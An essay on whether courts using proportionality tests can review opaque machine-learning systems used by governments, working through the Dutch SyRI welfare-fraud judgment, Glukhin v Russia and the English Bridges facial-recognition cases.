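# Can courts using proportionality tests review opaque learned systems?

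## What a proportionality test asks and what makes a learned system opaque

Proportionality is a standard courts use to decide whether a public authority may limit a person's rights. Few rights in European law are absolute. The police may search a home and a tax office may read bank records, if the intrusion has a good enough reason and goes no further than that reason warrants. The judge asks in turn what the measure is for, whether it helps, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the gain is worth the harm. Lord Reed (2026), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, traces the idea through Aquinas back to Aristotle, and finds it in Magna Carta, under which a free man's fine for a trivial offence had to match the offence. It became a standard of review in British courts much later, with the Human Rights Act, in force since October 2000.

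The measure a court reviews is increasingly a piece of software. A benefits office ranks claimants by how likely they are to be cheating, or a police force compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Many of these are learned systems, meaning that their rules or weights were fitted to past data by a computer rather than written by a person. A judge needs facts about what the measure does, but learned systems are often opaque, meaning that outsiders cannot find out how they reach their results. How much this opacity hampers a court depends on which facts each question in the proportionality test requires and why those facts are missing.

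### The questions and their three forms

Paul De Hert's *Proportionality in Modern Regulatory States Confused about Priorities* (2024) gives the textbook version of the test. A measure that restricts a right must pursue a legitimate aim. It must be suitable, meaning that it can help achieve that aim. It must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would work equally well. Finally, it must strike a fair balance, meaning that its benefit justifies the harm to the right.

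Three formulations of the test matter most for software. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, family life, home and correspondence, and its second paragraph sets the conditions for interfering with them. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), written by the court's registry and not binding on its judges, explains those conditions. Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights governs limits on all Charter rights. The *Guidelines on assessing the proportionality of measures that limit the fundamental rights* (2019) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, break Article 52(1) into steps. British judges use four questions from the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013).

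| | Article 8(2) of the Convention | Article 52(1) of the Charter | *Bank Mellat* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | A listed interest, such as public safety, economic wellbeing or preventing crime | An objective of general interest that the EU recognises, or the rights of others | An objective important enough to justify limiting a right |
| Suitability | No separate step, but a measure with no rational connection to a listed aim fails | The measure must "genuinely meet" the objective | A rational connection to the objective |
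| Necessity | A "pressing social need" | The measure must be necessary | No less intrusive measure would serve without unacceptably compromising the objective |
| Fair balance | Proportionate to the aim, for relevant and sufficient reasons | Proportionate, and the essence of the right must survive | Severity of the effects against the importance of the objective, so far as the measure advances it |

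In *Bank Mellat*, the Treasury had cut one Iranian bank off from the UK's financial markets to hinder Iran's nuclear programme. The court set the order aside by five votes to four because the risk came with banking as such, comparable banks posed the same risk, and nobody had justified singling out this one. A person with a high fraud score might make nearly the same complaint. The four dissenters thought that the Treasury had good reasons for its choice and deserved wide latitude. In 2025 the court unanimously confirmed that the *Bank Mellat* questions are the right ones, according to the law firm Dechert's *UK Supreme Court Sets a High Bar for Challenges to Sanctions Designations*.

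Judges don't always follow the stages of the proportionality test closely. De Hert argues that the stages are largely an academic construction, and that European courts often reason without a strict structure and give themselves leeway. US courts instead use strict, intermediate and rational basis scrutiny, which differ in how much justification judges demand from the government.

### Legality comes first

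Before weighing anything, a court decides the question of legality, which is whether the measure rests on law of sufficient quality. People must be able to find the rules and to foresee, at least roughly, when and how officials may use them, and the rules must contain safeguards against arbitrary use. The EDPS treats this order as compulsory under the Charter, so if the law is not accessible and foreseeable, the measure is unlawful and the analysis stops. Strasbourg judges work in much the same way. Once they find that an interference was not "in accordance with the law", they have found a violation and need not ask whether the measure was useful or excessive. They sometimes combine the two inquiries, as in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), where they thought legality and necessity too closely linked to separate.

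One reason for the order is that a judge can hardly weigh a power that has no fixed limits. The order also has a practical advantage with software, because a judge can read a statute or a police policy without examining the program. In *Thompson*, an English case on live facial recognition, the court reviewed the rules for using the system and not the model.

Judges disagree about how much legality covers. In *Gallagher* (2019), a case about the disclosure of old criminal records, the majority of the UK Supreme Court confined it to accessibility and foreseeability. Lord Kerr disagreed, holding that the safeguards must also allow a proper assessment of whether the interference is proportionate, according to UKSC Blog's summary of his judgment. On his view, a system whose effects nobody can measure might fail at this first stage, whereas on the majority's view the problem would arise only later,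 when the court considers suitability and balance.

### Who must prove what, and how hard the judges look

An applicant in Strasbourg must show that the complaint concerns an interest that Article 8 protects. The government must then show that the interference pursued a legitimate aim and responded to a pressing social need. This should help people challenging secret software, because a government that discloses nothing about the software will struggle to meet its burden. A Dutch court ruled against the state on roughly this basis in the case of SyRI, a welfare-fraud detection system whose workings the state would not disclose. The applicant's burden can still be hard to meet, since people who don't know that a score exists will struggle to show that it affected them. De Hert also complains that European courts leave the burden of proof vaguer than American courts do.

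The burden is also lighter when judges defer. The European Court of Human Rights leaves national authorities some latitude, called the "margin of appreciation". This margin is narrower where an important part of a person's existence or identity is at stake, and wider where European states disagree about a sensitive moral question or a state has to balance competing rights. The court also considers how well parliament and the national courts examined the measure, and what procedural safeguards were available to the individual.

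British judges use the same phrase for the respect they owe to ministers. The UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025) shows how far this respect can soften the test. The government had frozen the worldwide assets of a British citizen as part of its sanctions against Russia. The majority held that a court must decide for itself whether a violation has occurred, but gave ministers a wide margin, reasoning that they know more about national security and foreign relations. It required only a "plausible contribution" to the aim to establish a rational connection. Lord Leggatt, dissenting, saw no rational connection. He thought judges abdicate their responsibility if they defer to the executive on whether its own decision strikes a fair balance.

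Wartime sanctions are an extreme case, and a benefits office could not count on the same deference. Deference to an authority's expertise also presupposes that the authority has that expertise. *Preserving Public Values in The Automated State* (Menéndez González and Syrrakos, 2024) describes a case in which the authority lacked it. The Home Office relied on an American test provider's voice recognition technology to detect cheating in language tests, without itself examining whether the technology was suitable. According to the paper, it deported thousands of people by mistake.

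### From data to a score, and from a score to an action

An invented example makes the mechanics easier to follow. A benefits agency pays 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 are cheating. That share, 2 percent, is the base rate: the proportion of the people examined who really are what the system looks for. The agency hires a firm to build a fraud score. The firm takes old files that investigators marked as fraud or not fraud, and a program adjusts its weights until its output for those files matches the investigators' findings as closely as possible. In the simplest design the score is a weighted sum,

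s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a fact about the claimant, such as the number of address changes in three years, and each w is a weight that the program has fitted. More elaborate designs send the facts through hundreds of small decision trees, or through the layers of a neural network. What comes out is still a number. In facial recognition the number measures how closely two faces resemble each other.

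The score has no effect on anybody until people at the agency choose a threshold, the value above which the agency acts. Their choice may depend on staffing as much as on statistics. Suppose the investigators can handle 5,000 cases a year, so the agency sets the threshold to flag 5,000 claimants. Of these, 1,000 are cheating and the other 4,000 are false alerts. Another 1,000 cheats score below the threshold and are missed. With a lower threshold, the agency might flag 12,000 people and catch 1,400 cheats, but with 10,600 false alerts. The model is identical in both cases, so a court that knew every weight but not the threshold could not tell how many people the measure affects.

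### What each question requires of the fraud score

To assess legality, the court needs the published rules, which are written down outside the model. A claimant should be able to learn from them that the agency scores people, what kinds of data it uses and what may follow from a high score. The rules should also restrain the officials who set the threshold.

The requirement of a legitimate aim is rarely hard to meet. Preventing fraud on public funds falls easily under the economic wellbeing of the country, and the European Court of Human Rights describes its own review at this stage as "quite succinct". A reviewing court needs to know little more than what the agency really uses the scores for.

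Testing suitability requires counting the system's results. Of the 5,000 claimants flagged, one in five was a cheat. A random 5,000 would include only about 100 cheats, so the score does ten times better than chance. The agency can know this only if it investigated the flagged claimants properly. To know that the system missed another 1,000 cheats, it must also have checked a sample of the claimants who were not flagged. If a court asked only for a plausible contribution, as in *Shvidler*, the agency could win with much weaker evidence.

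The necessity test compares a measure with a less intrusive alternative, often one that nobody has built. For example, a list of five hand-written rules might use only payroll and tax records, while the learned score also uses health and neighbourhood data. With 5,000 flags each, suppose the list would find 900 cheats and the score 1,000. Under the textbook wording, the alternative must be equally effective, so the agency can argue that the list fails because it misses 100 cheats. Under *Bank Mellat*, the court asks whether losing those 100 would unacceptably compromise the fight against fraud, and a judge might well decide that it would not. Under either wording, the court can't make the comparison unless someone has tried the list.

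Fair balance depends on what happens to the 4,000. A letter asking for a payslip is a small burden, but a family can lose its home after three months without rent money. It also depends on who the 4,000 are, because the total would be the same if nearly all of them came from one poor district. Menéndez González and Syrrakos worry that proportionality, which traditionally focuses on particular circumstances, is ill-suited to harms that software spreads across whole groups. That is a fair worry about how courts habitually apply the test, but a judge following the four questions can still ask for the figures by district.

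Most of these facts concern the system's results and what officials do with them. Few require anyone to trace how the system turned a particular claimant's file into a score. That process matters more when a claimant asks why the agency picked her and not her neighbour, or when she suspects that her score depends on something the law forbids the agency to use, such as her ethnic origin.

### Three sources of opacity

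In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell separated three sources of opacity in machine learning, and they call for different remedies. The first is secrecy. The agency may fear that cheats will learn to avoid detection, and the firm may want to protect its trade secrets. The second is lack of expertise. Even if the code is disclosed, the judge and the claimant may be unable to read it. The third is complexity. A large model may combine thousands of weights in ways that leave even its engineers unable to explain intelligibly why one file scored 0.81 and another 0.34.

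A court can remove secrecy by ordering full disclosure, or reduce it by ordering closed inspection, in which the court or a regulator sees the material but the other party sees only part of it or none. Overcoming a lack of expertise takes time and money. The court can hear experts, but a claimant on benefits may be unable to pay for one. A disclosure order does not remove complexity. If even the engineers do not know the reason for a score, the order will give the judge only a file of weights. The judge can still ask for tests, such as running the system on cases with known answers and counting the errors, or changing one fact in a case to see whether the score changes.

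Missing records can also look like opacity. If the agency never checked a sample of unflagged claimants, it has no figure for how many cheats escaped, and a court cannot obtain one by ordering disclosure. The outcome may then depend on who bears the burden of proof.

"Opaque" and "learned" are different properties, although people often conflate them. The five hand-written rules are entirely opaque to claimants if the agency keeps them secret. A learned weighted sum with eight factors is simple enough that, once the agency publishes it, anyone with a calculator can work out their own score. An objection to secrecy therefore applies equally to hand-written and learned systems, but publication would make the secret rules fully transparent while leaving a large neural network about as hard to follow as before.

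## View one: a court can rule against a state that will not show how its system works

On this view, a court can rule against a government that keeps its software secret because the state bears the burden of proof. If the state withholds the facts that its justification needs, it should lose. The judges have to identify which questions the state has left unanswered and check whether anything else protects the people it has scored. They can do this without understanding the model or even seeing it.

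The leading example is The Hague District Court's judgment of 5 February 2020, which struck down the legislation behind SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or "risk indication system"), a system Dutch authorities used to look for benefit and tax fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes it as one of the first rulings to invalidate a welfare-fraud system for breaching the right to privacy. Three years later, the European Court of Human Rights drew inferences from a government's silence in a case about facial recognition on the Moscow underground. The two cases strongly support the view that secrecy need not protect a system from review, but they are much weaker authority on systems that nobody can explain.

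### What outsiders knew about SyRI

Dutch authorities were comparing people's records long before SyRI had a statutory basis. In a project called Waterproof, launched in 2005, they used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. Low use could suggest that a claimant was living with a partner at another address, according to *Siri's evil sister*, an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG. Parliament gave SyRI a statutory basis from January 2014. The data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on bills, had objected to the plans. Wieringa's *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability*, which reconstructs the system's history from public records, found that both chambers still passed the law without a debate.

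The legislation let public bodies combine the 17 categories of data listed in paragraph 4.17 of the judgment. They include work, tax, property, housing, debts, pensions, education and whether a person has health insurance. The judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify (paragraph 6.98).

A project began when several bodies, such as a municipality and the tax office, asked the minister of social affairs for it. A foundation called the Information Bureau replaced names with codes, merged the files and compared them with a risk model. It then restored the names of the people the model had flagged and sent their data to an analysis unit in the ministry's inspectorate. Staff there decided who deserved a "risk report", a finding that somebody was worth investigating. The report could stay in a register for two years, and no rule required anyone to tell the person about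 it.

During the proceedings the state explained a little about the scoring (paragraph 6.89). The model awarded points for each risk indicator, with more points for those less likely to occur. If the total fell below a cut-off, there was no hit. The government had published a few examples of indicators, such as a bank balance that grows steeply within a year, or several lock-up garages combined with several vehicles registered in a short time. It kept the real list secret, along with the cut-off and the method the inspectorate used for its final selection.

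The state said it would not disclose how the model worked because people would adjust their behaviour if they knew what it looked for. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that it had given Parliament the same answer. When campaigners made a freedom of information request covering 113 documents, the ministry released 12 in full and 52 in part, and Wieringa notes that some of these had little left but a title.

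### What the state won without showing its model

A coalition of civil society groups brought the case, and the trade union federation FNV joined it. Two writers also sued, but the court held their claims inadmissible because they could not point to anything suggesting that SyRI had processed their data (paragraph 6.15). Dutch law let the organisations sue in the general interest, so they did not need such evidence. In a country without such actions, a claim like this one might fail before the state has to justify itself.

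The claimants described SyRI as a dragnet that used data mining and deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), while the state described it as a simple decision tree that looked for discrepancies between existing records. In paragraph 6.49, the judges said they could not assess the state's description because the state had disclosed neither the model nor the indicators and had offered no other objectively verifiable information. They called this a deliberate choice by the state.

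Based on what ministers had told Parliament, the court accepted that the authorities were not then using deep learning (6.51), but it added that the legislation left room for it (6.63). A harsher court might have responded to the state's refusal to show how SyRI worked by treating the claimants' description as true. Nobody outside government knows whether SyRI was ever a learned system, so the case is better evidence about secrecy than about machine learning.

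The judges then left the question of legality open, following *S. and Marper* (6.72). Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021) regret this in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*. They argue that the court gave the secrecy some legitimacy by leaving the question open, because the secrecy came to look like a defect that the government could fix with enough safeguards.

The state won on necessity in the general sense. The parties agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, and the judges found a pressing social need, citing uncontested estimates of 153 million euros in social security fraud and between half a billion and a billion in welfare fraud (6.76). The claimants objected that SyRI's projects had produced nothing. The court replied that Strasbourg case law did not require the state to establish effectiveness beforehand, and that SyRI was not an unsuitable instrument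 (6.77). The claimants also proposed demanding more proof when people first apply for benefits, as an alternative to SyRI. The court rejected this argument because they had not supplied enough facts to show that stricter checks would remove the need for SyRI.

The judges therefore did not hold the state to its burden at every stage. They were generous to the state on whether the system was effective, and they required the claimants, who knew far less about the system than the state did, to prove there was an alternative.

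The judges' generosity about SyRI's effectiveness is harder to defend, because useful evidence was available without opening the model. Wieringa describes two final project reports from 2018. In Eindhoven, the team largely worked around SyRI for half of its investigation because of problems such as poor data, and did not use it at all for the other half. In Capelle aan den IJssel, the system yielded no insights that other methods had not already produced, and nobody pursued its leads. These projects were small and don't prove that the idea could never work. But a court testing suitability could have started with such reports, which take no technical expertise to read.

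### Where secrecy cost the state the case

The state lost on fair balance. The judges in The Hague began with *S. and Marper*, a case about the British police keeping fingerprints, cell samples and DNA profiles, in which the Strasbourg court said that any state claiming a pioneer role in new technologies "bears special responsibility for striking the right balance". The Netherlands claimed no such role, and the judges acknowledged that the facts were different (6.84). They applied the principle anyway, partly because people find it hard to gauge how a system like SyRI affects their private lives (6.85). Appelman and colleagues read this as setting a stricter standard for governments that adopt such technology. The judgment stretches the original statement, though, and another court could reasonably decline to follow it.

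The judges also interpreted Article 8 using principles from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which required the state to be open about its use of data, use data only for specified purposes, and process no more than those purposes needed. Appelman and colleagues find this legal link poorly argued. The Convention and EU law are separate systems, and the court could have applied the GDPR directly alongside Article 8. If their criticism is right, the Convention is a weaker basis for the demand for transparency than the judgment suggests.

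The court applied these principles to SyRI and found several gaps. The legislation did not specify which facts could justify treating someone as a higher risk (6.87). The state said that its inspectorate had validated the model, but gave the court no means of checking this (6.89). The judges could not verify what steps the decision tree contained, and found it difficult to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report (6.90).

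The judges were also worried about discrimination. The authorities had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts, which the judges did not think was necessarily disproportionate. The judges did not find that SyRI discriminated, but they saw a risk that it would make connections based on poverty or an immigration background (6.93), and they could not tell whether the authorities had neutralised that risk (6.94). Officials checked the hits before making a risk report, but how they selected them was also secret, so the check did not reassure the court.

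Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, supported the claimants in a brief submitted days before the hearing in October 2019. Such interventions are rare in Dutch courts, and van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think this one probably influenced the outcome. The judges cite Alston as backing the claimants' argument that SyRI stigmatised whole neighbourhoods (6.92). In a report on Britain's welfare system, Alston had argued more broadly that without transparency the right to contest a decision is "illusory".

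In its central conclusion, at paragraph 6.95, the court said it could not conclude that SyRI's interference with private life would always be proportionate without insight into the indicators and the model, or at least further legal safeguards to compensate for the lack of insight.

The judges also held that the safeguards for individual projects were insufficient, given the large amount of data (6.106). Each participating body decided for itself whether its own data were necessary. Nobody independent looked at the combined files before the minister approved a project (6.99). A national steering group gave advice, but the advice was not binding, and the group's members represented organisations with an interest in catching fraud (6.101). The state had not carried out a separate data protection impact assessment for each project, although there had been only five projects (6.105).

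The ruling required less of the state than Human Rights Watch (2020) suggested when it welcomed the decision and wrote that the court "was not persuaded" that authorities had to hide how the model worked. The claimants had also asked the court to order the state to disclose the models used in two projects, and the judges refused (6.115). They said that a separate administrative procedure was available for such requests, and that the unlawfulness of the legislation did not oblige the state to reveal the model to the claimants.

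### Silence about facial recognition

The state in SyRI admitted using the system but hid how it worked, whereas the government in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) would not say whether it had used one.

In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist holding a banner about his prosecution. Police found photographs and a video of the protest on a public Telegram channel. These did not include Glukhin's name, but officers identified him in less than two days and arrested him at an underground station a week after the protest. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros, for failing to notify the authorities of a demonstration using a "quickly (de)assembled object". Glukhin said the police had told him that facial recognition cameras had identified him.

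Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition. Russian law did not require them to record its use or to give him access to any record. The Strasbourg judges put a specific question to the government, which did not comment on it. They then considered the other evidence (paragraphs 69 to 72). The police report did not explain how officers had identified him, and nobody had offered another explanation for how quickly they did so. Public reports described the use of facial recognition against other protesters. The government had also defended its actions by citing a decree on installing cameras that could detect and identify people in the underground, which the judges took as an implicit admission. They accepted "in the particular circumstances of the case" that the police had used the technology to identify Glukhin and to find him.

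This inference from a state's silence goes further than anything in SyRI, and it helps with the problem that defeated the two Dutch writers' claims. It does not establish a general rule that silence proves the allegation. Glukhin had several pieces of circumstantial evidence, and a person whom a benefits office quietly ranks as a high risk may have none. Russia was also an unusual opponent. It had stopped communicating with the court in March 2022 and left the Convention that September, so it was in no position to repair its case.

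Once the judges had established that the police used facial recognition, they needed to know very little about it. They had "strong doubts" about the law, which allowed the processing of biometric data in connection with any judicial proceedings and set no limits on whom the police could target (paragraph 83). But, as in SyRI, they considered legality together with necessity and decided the case on necessity. They called the measures particularly intrusive and required a high level of justification, with the highest level for live facial recognition (86). The data also revealed Glukhin's political opinions, which deserve extra protection. Yet the offence was minor, and nobody had accused Glukhin, a peaceful protester, of blocking traffic, damaging property or endangering anyone (88). Using the technology on peaceful protesters could deter others from protesting. The court unanimously found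 that its use against Glukhin met no pressing social need and violated Article 8 (89 to 91).

The court would have reached the same result if the software had never made a mistake. Its reasoning about necessity therefore does not help with a harder case, in which the crime is serious and the parties dispute how often the system identifies the wrong person. The judges said they were not deciding whether facial recognition was justified in general (85). Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, likewise concludes that the court considered the technology highly intrusive but not inconsistent with fundamental rights.

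### Would disclosure have saved SyRI?

If the Dutch state had given the judges the whole model, they could have checked whether it was a simple decision tree and whether evidence supported the indicators. The state would have had a better chance, but the legislation would probably still have failed.

One reason is that the claimants were attacking the legislation, not a single version of the software. The rules allowed the ministry to adjust its model and develop new ones, so the judges would have learned little about later models by examining the current one. The other reason is that disclosure would not have provided an independent check before each project. The judges said that secrecy made this problem worse, since the model affects which data a project needs (6.100). But they reached a separate conclusion on the lack of review, and publishing a list of indicators would not have addressed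 it.

SyRI might also have survived with its model still secret. Paragraph 6.95 allows for safeguards that compensate for a lack of insight. The judges did not specify which safeguards would suffice, but their complaints suggest independent review, impact assessments and notice to the people concerned. The state might also have shown the model to the court alone, though this would have had its own difficulties. Dutch courts had already accepted some matching of records to select people for inspection, where the authorities exchanged a limited set of data and objective criteria justified the risk profiles (6.102).

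Because the judges relied on all these circumstances in combination (6.86), nobody can say which of them was decisive. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that little can be learned from the judgment about automated fraud detection in general, since it is limited to the circumstances of the case. They still consider it an important reminder that governments must respect privacy and data protection when they look for fraud. Their assessment seems right for a first-instance ruling on a system that was unusually secretive and used an unusually wide range of data. A government with fewer data categories and a proper reviewer could quite easily distinguish its own system from this one.

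Appelman and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection, arguing that transparency is largely a precondition for the real assessment, which is whether the state may treat people this way at all. A long dispute over what to disclose could distract from that question and make discrimination look like a technical fault that engineers can fix. They still agree that courts need some minimum of insight into a system, and that the Dutch state did not provide it.

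The SyRI judgment partly supports critics of this view. The judges never decided whether it was fair to search only poor neighbourhoods, or how suspicion affects the people living there. Defenders of the court can reply that it didn't need to, since the claimants had already won, and that it couldn't have measured the effects without information the state was withholding. Both replies are sound, but they also show that such a ruling settles very little about what happens once a government discloses how its system works.

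### A model that is open but unreadable

A government could cooperate fully and the court could still be unable to understand the system, for instance if it is a large neural network whose scores nobody can explain. The SyRI reasoning applies only partly to this case.

The argument from withheld evidence no longer works when the system is a large network. The outcome in The Hague seemed fair partly because the state could have answered the judges' questions and chose not to. The Correspondent's *Can you expect algorithms to be unbiased?* quotes Maxim Februari, one of the two writers whose claims failed, who contrasted a biased civil servant with a system "that is opaque even to the court". He argued that judges in a state under the rule of law must be able to review what the government does. A large network can prevent that review just as thoroughly, but the court then has no refusal to hold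 against the state.

The argument about self-defence applies much better to learned systems. The judges asked how a person could contest a risk report without knowing how it came about. Thousands of published weights would not help her do that. A court that followed the reasoning in paragraph 6.90 could therefore rule against a government that disclosed only the network.

The concern about discrimination also applies, but the government might be able to address it. An auditor can check whether a network flags too many people with an immigration background by comparing its false alerts across groups, without tracing any single score. If an independent body did this before each project and published the results, the government could present the testing as the kind of compensating safeguard that paragraph 6.95 allows. It is unclear whether the judges would have accepted such testing, because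 nobody offered them any.

The claimants quoted advice from the Council of State (6.46) that would support a firmer rule, but the judges did not adopt the passage as their own reasoning. The Council warned that the human user of a self-learning system does not understand why the system sees a connection, so an authority that relies on the system even in part cannot properly justify its decisions. That would count against every unintelligible model, however much of it the state disclosed. The judges relied on the Council's advice for a narrower point, that analysing large data sets can lead to unjustified exclusion or discrimination whether or not deep learning is used (6.91).

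### What the Netherlands did next

The ruling came too late to stop any of the five projects. According to Wieringa, two had finished and municipalities had cancelled the other three by July 2019, seven months before the judgment. One of the claimants' lawyers said the main purpose of the case was to start a public debate. Wieringa concludes that scrutiny before a system comes into use matters most, because other institutions struggle to make up for its absence later. The history of SyRI supports this, since two official advisers had objected years before anyone sued.

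The government announced on 23 April 2020 that it would not appeal, saying it wanted to learn from the case and create a new system. That year it put before Parliament a broader law on data processing by partnerships, known by its Dutch initials WGS, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI". Appelman and colleagues describe the version under discussion in 2021, which covered financial fraud, money laundering, organised crime and complex health and safety cases. It did not cover welfare fraud, but the government could add further fields by decree. Appelman and colleagues thought such a framework law was hard to reconcile with the state's special responsibility, because it left most of the details until after Parliament had voted.

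According to the record of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, the lower house passed the bill on 17 December 2020, but the senate did not debate it until June 2024. The senate then approved the law, which took effect on 1 March 2025 for four partnerships, the technology magazine Computable reported. These partnerships can exchange data between public authorities and private organisations such as banks.

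Some of the changes respond to gaps the judges identified. Partnerships must notify people when exchanging data about them, although there are exceptions. The law also sets criteria for which cases may lead to data processing and creates committees to advise on whether the processing is lawful, according to Security Management's *Senaat stemt in met wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden*. Advice may not be enough, because one of the court's complaints about SyRI's steering group was that nobody had to follow its advice.

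The groups that had won the SyRI case still opposed the new law a month before the senate debated it. In a letter to the senate, *Brief SyRI coalitie inzake voorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking door Samenwerkingsverbanden* (SyRI-coalitie, 2024), they warned that partnerships could pool suspicions and entire blacklists as well as facts. They pointed to the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters.

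Parliament did restrict the power to extend the law by decree. An amendment published in the official gazette, the Staatsblad (2024), requires the government to follow such a decree with a bill on the same subject as soon as possible. If either chamber rejects the bill, the government must withdraw the decree at once.

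## View two: a court should review the rules of use and not the model

English judges have reviewed live facial recognition mainly by reading the rules the police write for it. They ask whether the rules are public and tell officers clearly enough whom they may look for and where. If so, the police have a proper legal basis for using the system, and it is up to the police and Parliament to decide whether using it is good policing. Opacity hinders this kind of review much less than it hindered review in the SyRI case.

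The High Court described this as a division of labour in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026). Courts resolve questions of law and are "not responsible for making political, social or economic choices" about how the police do their job (paragraph 5). Under the Human Rights Act, judges must still decide whether an interference is proportionate if a claimant asks them to. The claimant in the first of the two leading English cases, from South Wales, did ask, and he lost on proportionality but won the case on other grounds. The claimants in the second, from London, did not ask.

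### A camera van in Cardiff

South Wales Police led the national trials of the technology. The force used it about 50 times at large public events between May 2017 and April 2019, and may have scanned 500,000 faces. For each deployment, officers drew up a watchlist of several hundred people. Commercial software called NeoFace Watch measured every passing face and compared it with the pictures on the list. When a similarity score passed the threshold, an officer looked at the two pictures and decided whether to send colleagues to speak to the person. The system immediately deleted the measurements of everyone who did not match.

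Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who lives in Cardiff, challenged two of these deployments. On 21 December 2017 he was within about ten feet of a camera van on a busy shopping street. The watchlists that day included 382 people wanted on warrants and 536 suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime. The software produced ten possible matches, of which eight were correct, and the police made two arrests. On 27 March 2018 Bridges was protesting outside a defence exhibition while cameras watched the entrance. The cameras picked out one woman, who had made a false bomb report at the same event the year before. The police took no action against her.

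Because the system deletes its data, nobody could check whether it had scanned Bridges. The police accepted "for pragmatic reasons" that it had, so he avoided the problem that defeated the two Dutch writers in the SyRI case. All sides wanted guidance before the technology spread to the rest of the country.

### Why the crowd did not count

In *R -v- The Chief Constable of South Wales Police and others* (2019), two High Court judges dismissed Bridges's claim. They applied the four *Bank Mellat* questions and found a fair balance. The police had announced the deployments, kept them short, confined them to a small area and used them to look for particular people. They had made two arrests on the first occasion. Nobody was wrongly arrested. The software had measured Bridges's face and discarded the result almost at once, and no officer had learned anything about him.

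The argument about proportionality had narrowed by the time *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) reached the Court of Appeal. Bridges's lawyers did not dispute the aim or the rational connection, and they did not address whether a less intrusive measure would have worked. The appeal judges therefore never considered whether officers carrying photographs could have made the same two arrests. The lawyers mainly objected to how the High Court had assessed fair balance. They argued that it had weighed the benefit to the whole community against the impact on one man, although the cameras had also scanned everyone else on the street.

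The Court of Appeal rejected this for two reasons. First, Bridges had framed his claim as a complaint about the use of the technology against him on two particular days. The judges accepted that if he had attacked a general measure, such as a policy or a statute, it might be right to count the effect on every person concerned (paragraph 140). Second, the effect on each passer-by was as negligible as the effect on Bridges, and a negligible effect does not gain weight because many people share it (paragraph 143).

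This reasoning has some merit, because if a court added up tiny harms, a large enough crowd of mildly annoyed people could outweigh the capture of a murderer. But the judges compared Bridges only with others whom the cameras scanned and the police left alone. People who suffer a false alert are in a different position, and their number grows with the number scanned. Unlike the court, the Metropolitan Police later adopted a policy under which a deployment becomes harder to justify the more people it affects.

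The judges dealt with the point because they had heard full argument, but they also acknowledged that they did not need to decide it, since the police had already lost on legality (131). That makes their remarks less binding on later courts, although the judges in the London case repeated them.

### Who, where and a faulty risk assessment

On legality, the Court of Appeal started from the principle that the more intrusive a measure is, the more precise its rules must be. It treated live facial recognition as more intrusive than a police database of notes on people who attended protests, but less intrusive than the older practice of keeping fingerprints and DNA that the Strasbourg court had condemned in *S. and Marper*. The judges placed it between the two because it was new, processed sensitive data, did so automatically, and scanned large numbers of people of no interest to the police, and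 they gave no weight to how hard the software was to understand.

The force's documents left too much to individual officers in deciding who could go on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. One watchlist category covered "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone of interest to the police (123 to 124). On location, the police could point only to a statement that they had tried the technology at all types of event, which described past practice and set no limit. The judges noted that the documents did not require officers to have reasonable grounds to expect people on the watchlist at the location (130), but declined to write the new rules themselves.

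Bridges had a more ambitious argument that matters for opaque systems in general. Lord Reed had written in an earlier case that legality requires safeguards that allow somebody to examine properly whether an interference is proportionate, which is close to Lord Kerr's position in *Gallagher*. The judges gave a "short answer": the Data Protection Act lets a court ask whether the police had a proper purpose and whether their means were strictly necessary (69). This gives courts a legal route to the question, but it does not show that anybody would have the facts about the software needed to answer it.

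The force also lost on its data protection impact assessment, which must identify the risks of processing personal data before the processing starts. The judges thought some criticisms of the assessment were unjustified. But it failed because the force had assumed that the deployments would comply with Article 8, and so had not dealt with the risks of leaving officers so much discretion (152 to 153). This defeat followed from the first and involved no separate finding about the technology.

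### A duty to look for bias

The last ground came closest to a review of the model. Under section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, public authorities must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The duty goes back to the 1999 inquiry that found institutional racism in the police investigation of the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager.

Bridges complained that the police had never tried to find out whether NeoFace Watch was worse at recognising women or people from ethnic minorities. He did not allege that it was. The High Court saw "an air of unreality" in this complaint because there was no firm evidence that the software was biased. The Court of Appeal disagreed (182). The public sector equality duty is meant to make an authority look for what it might otherwise miss, so an authority that has not looked cannot rely on the lack of evidence.

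The police pointed out that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The judges replied that people make mistakes too, particularly when identifying strangers, and that in any case the force could not learn from checking individual matches whether its software was biased (185).

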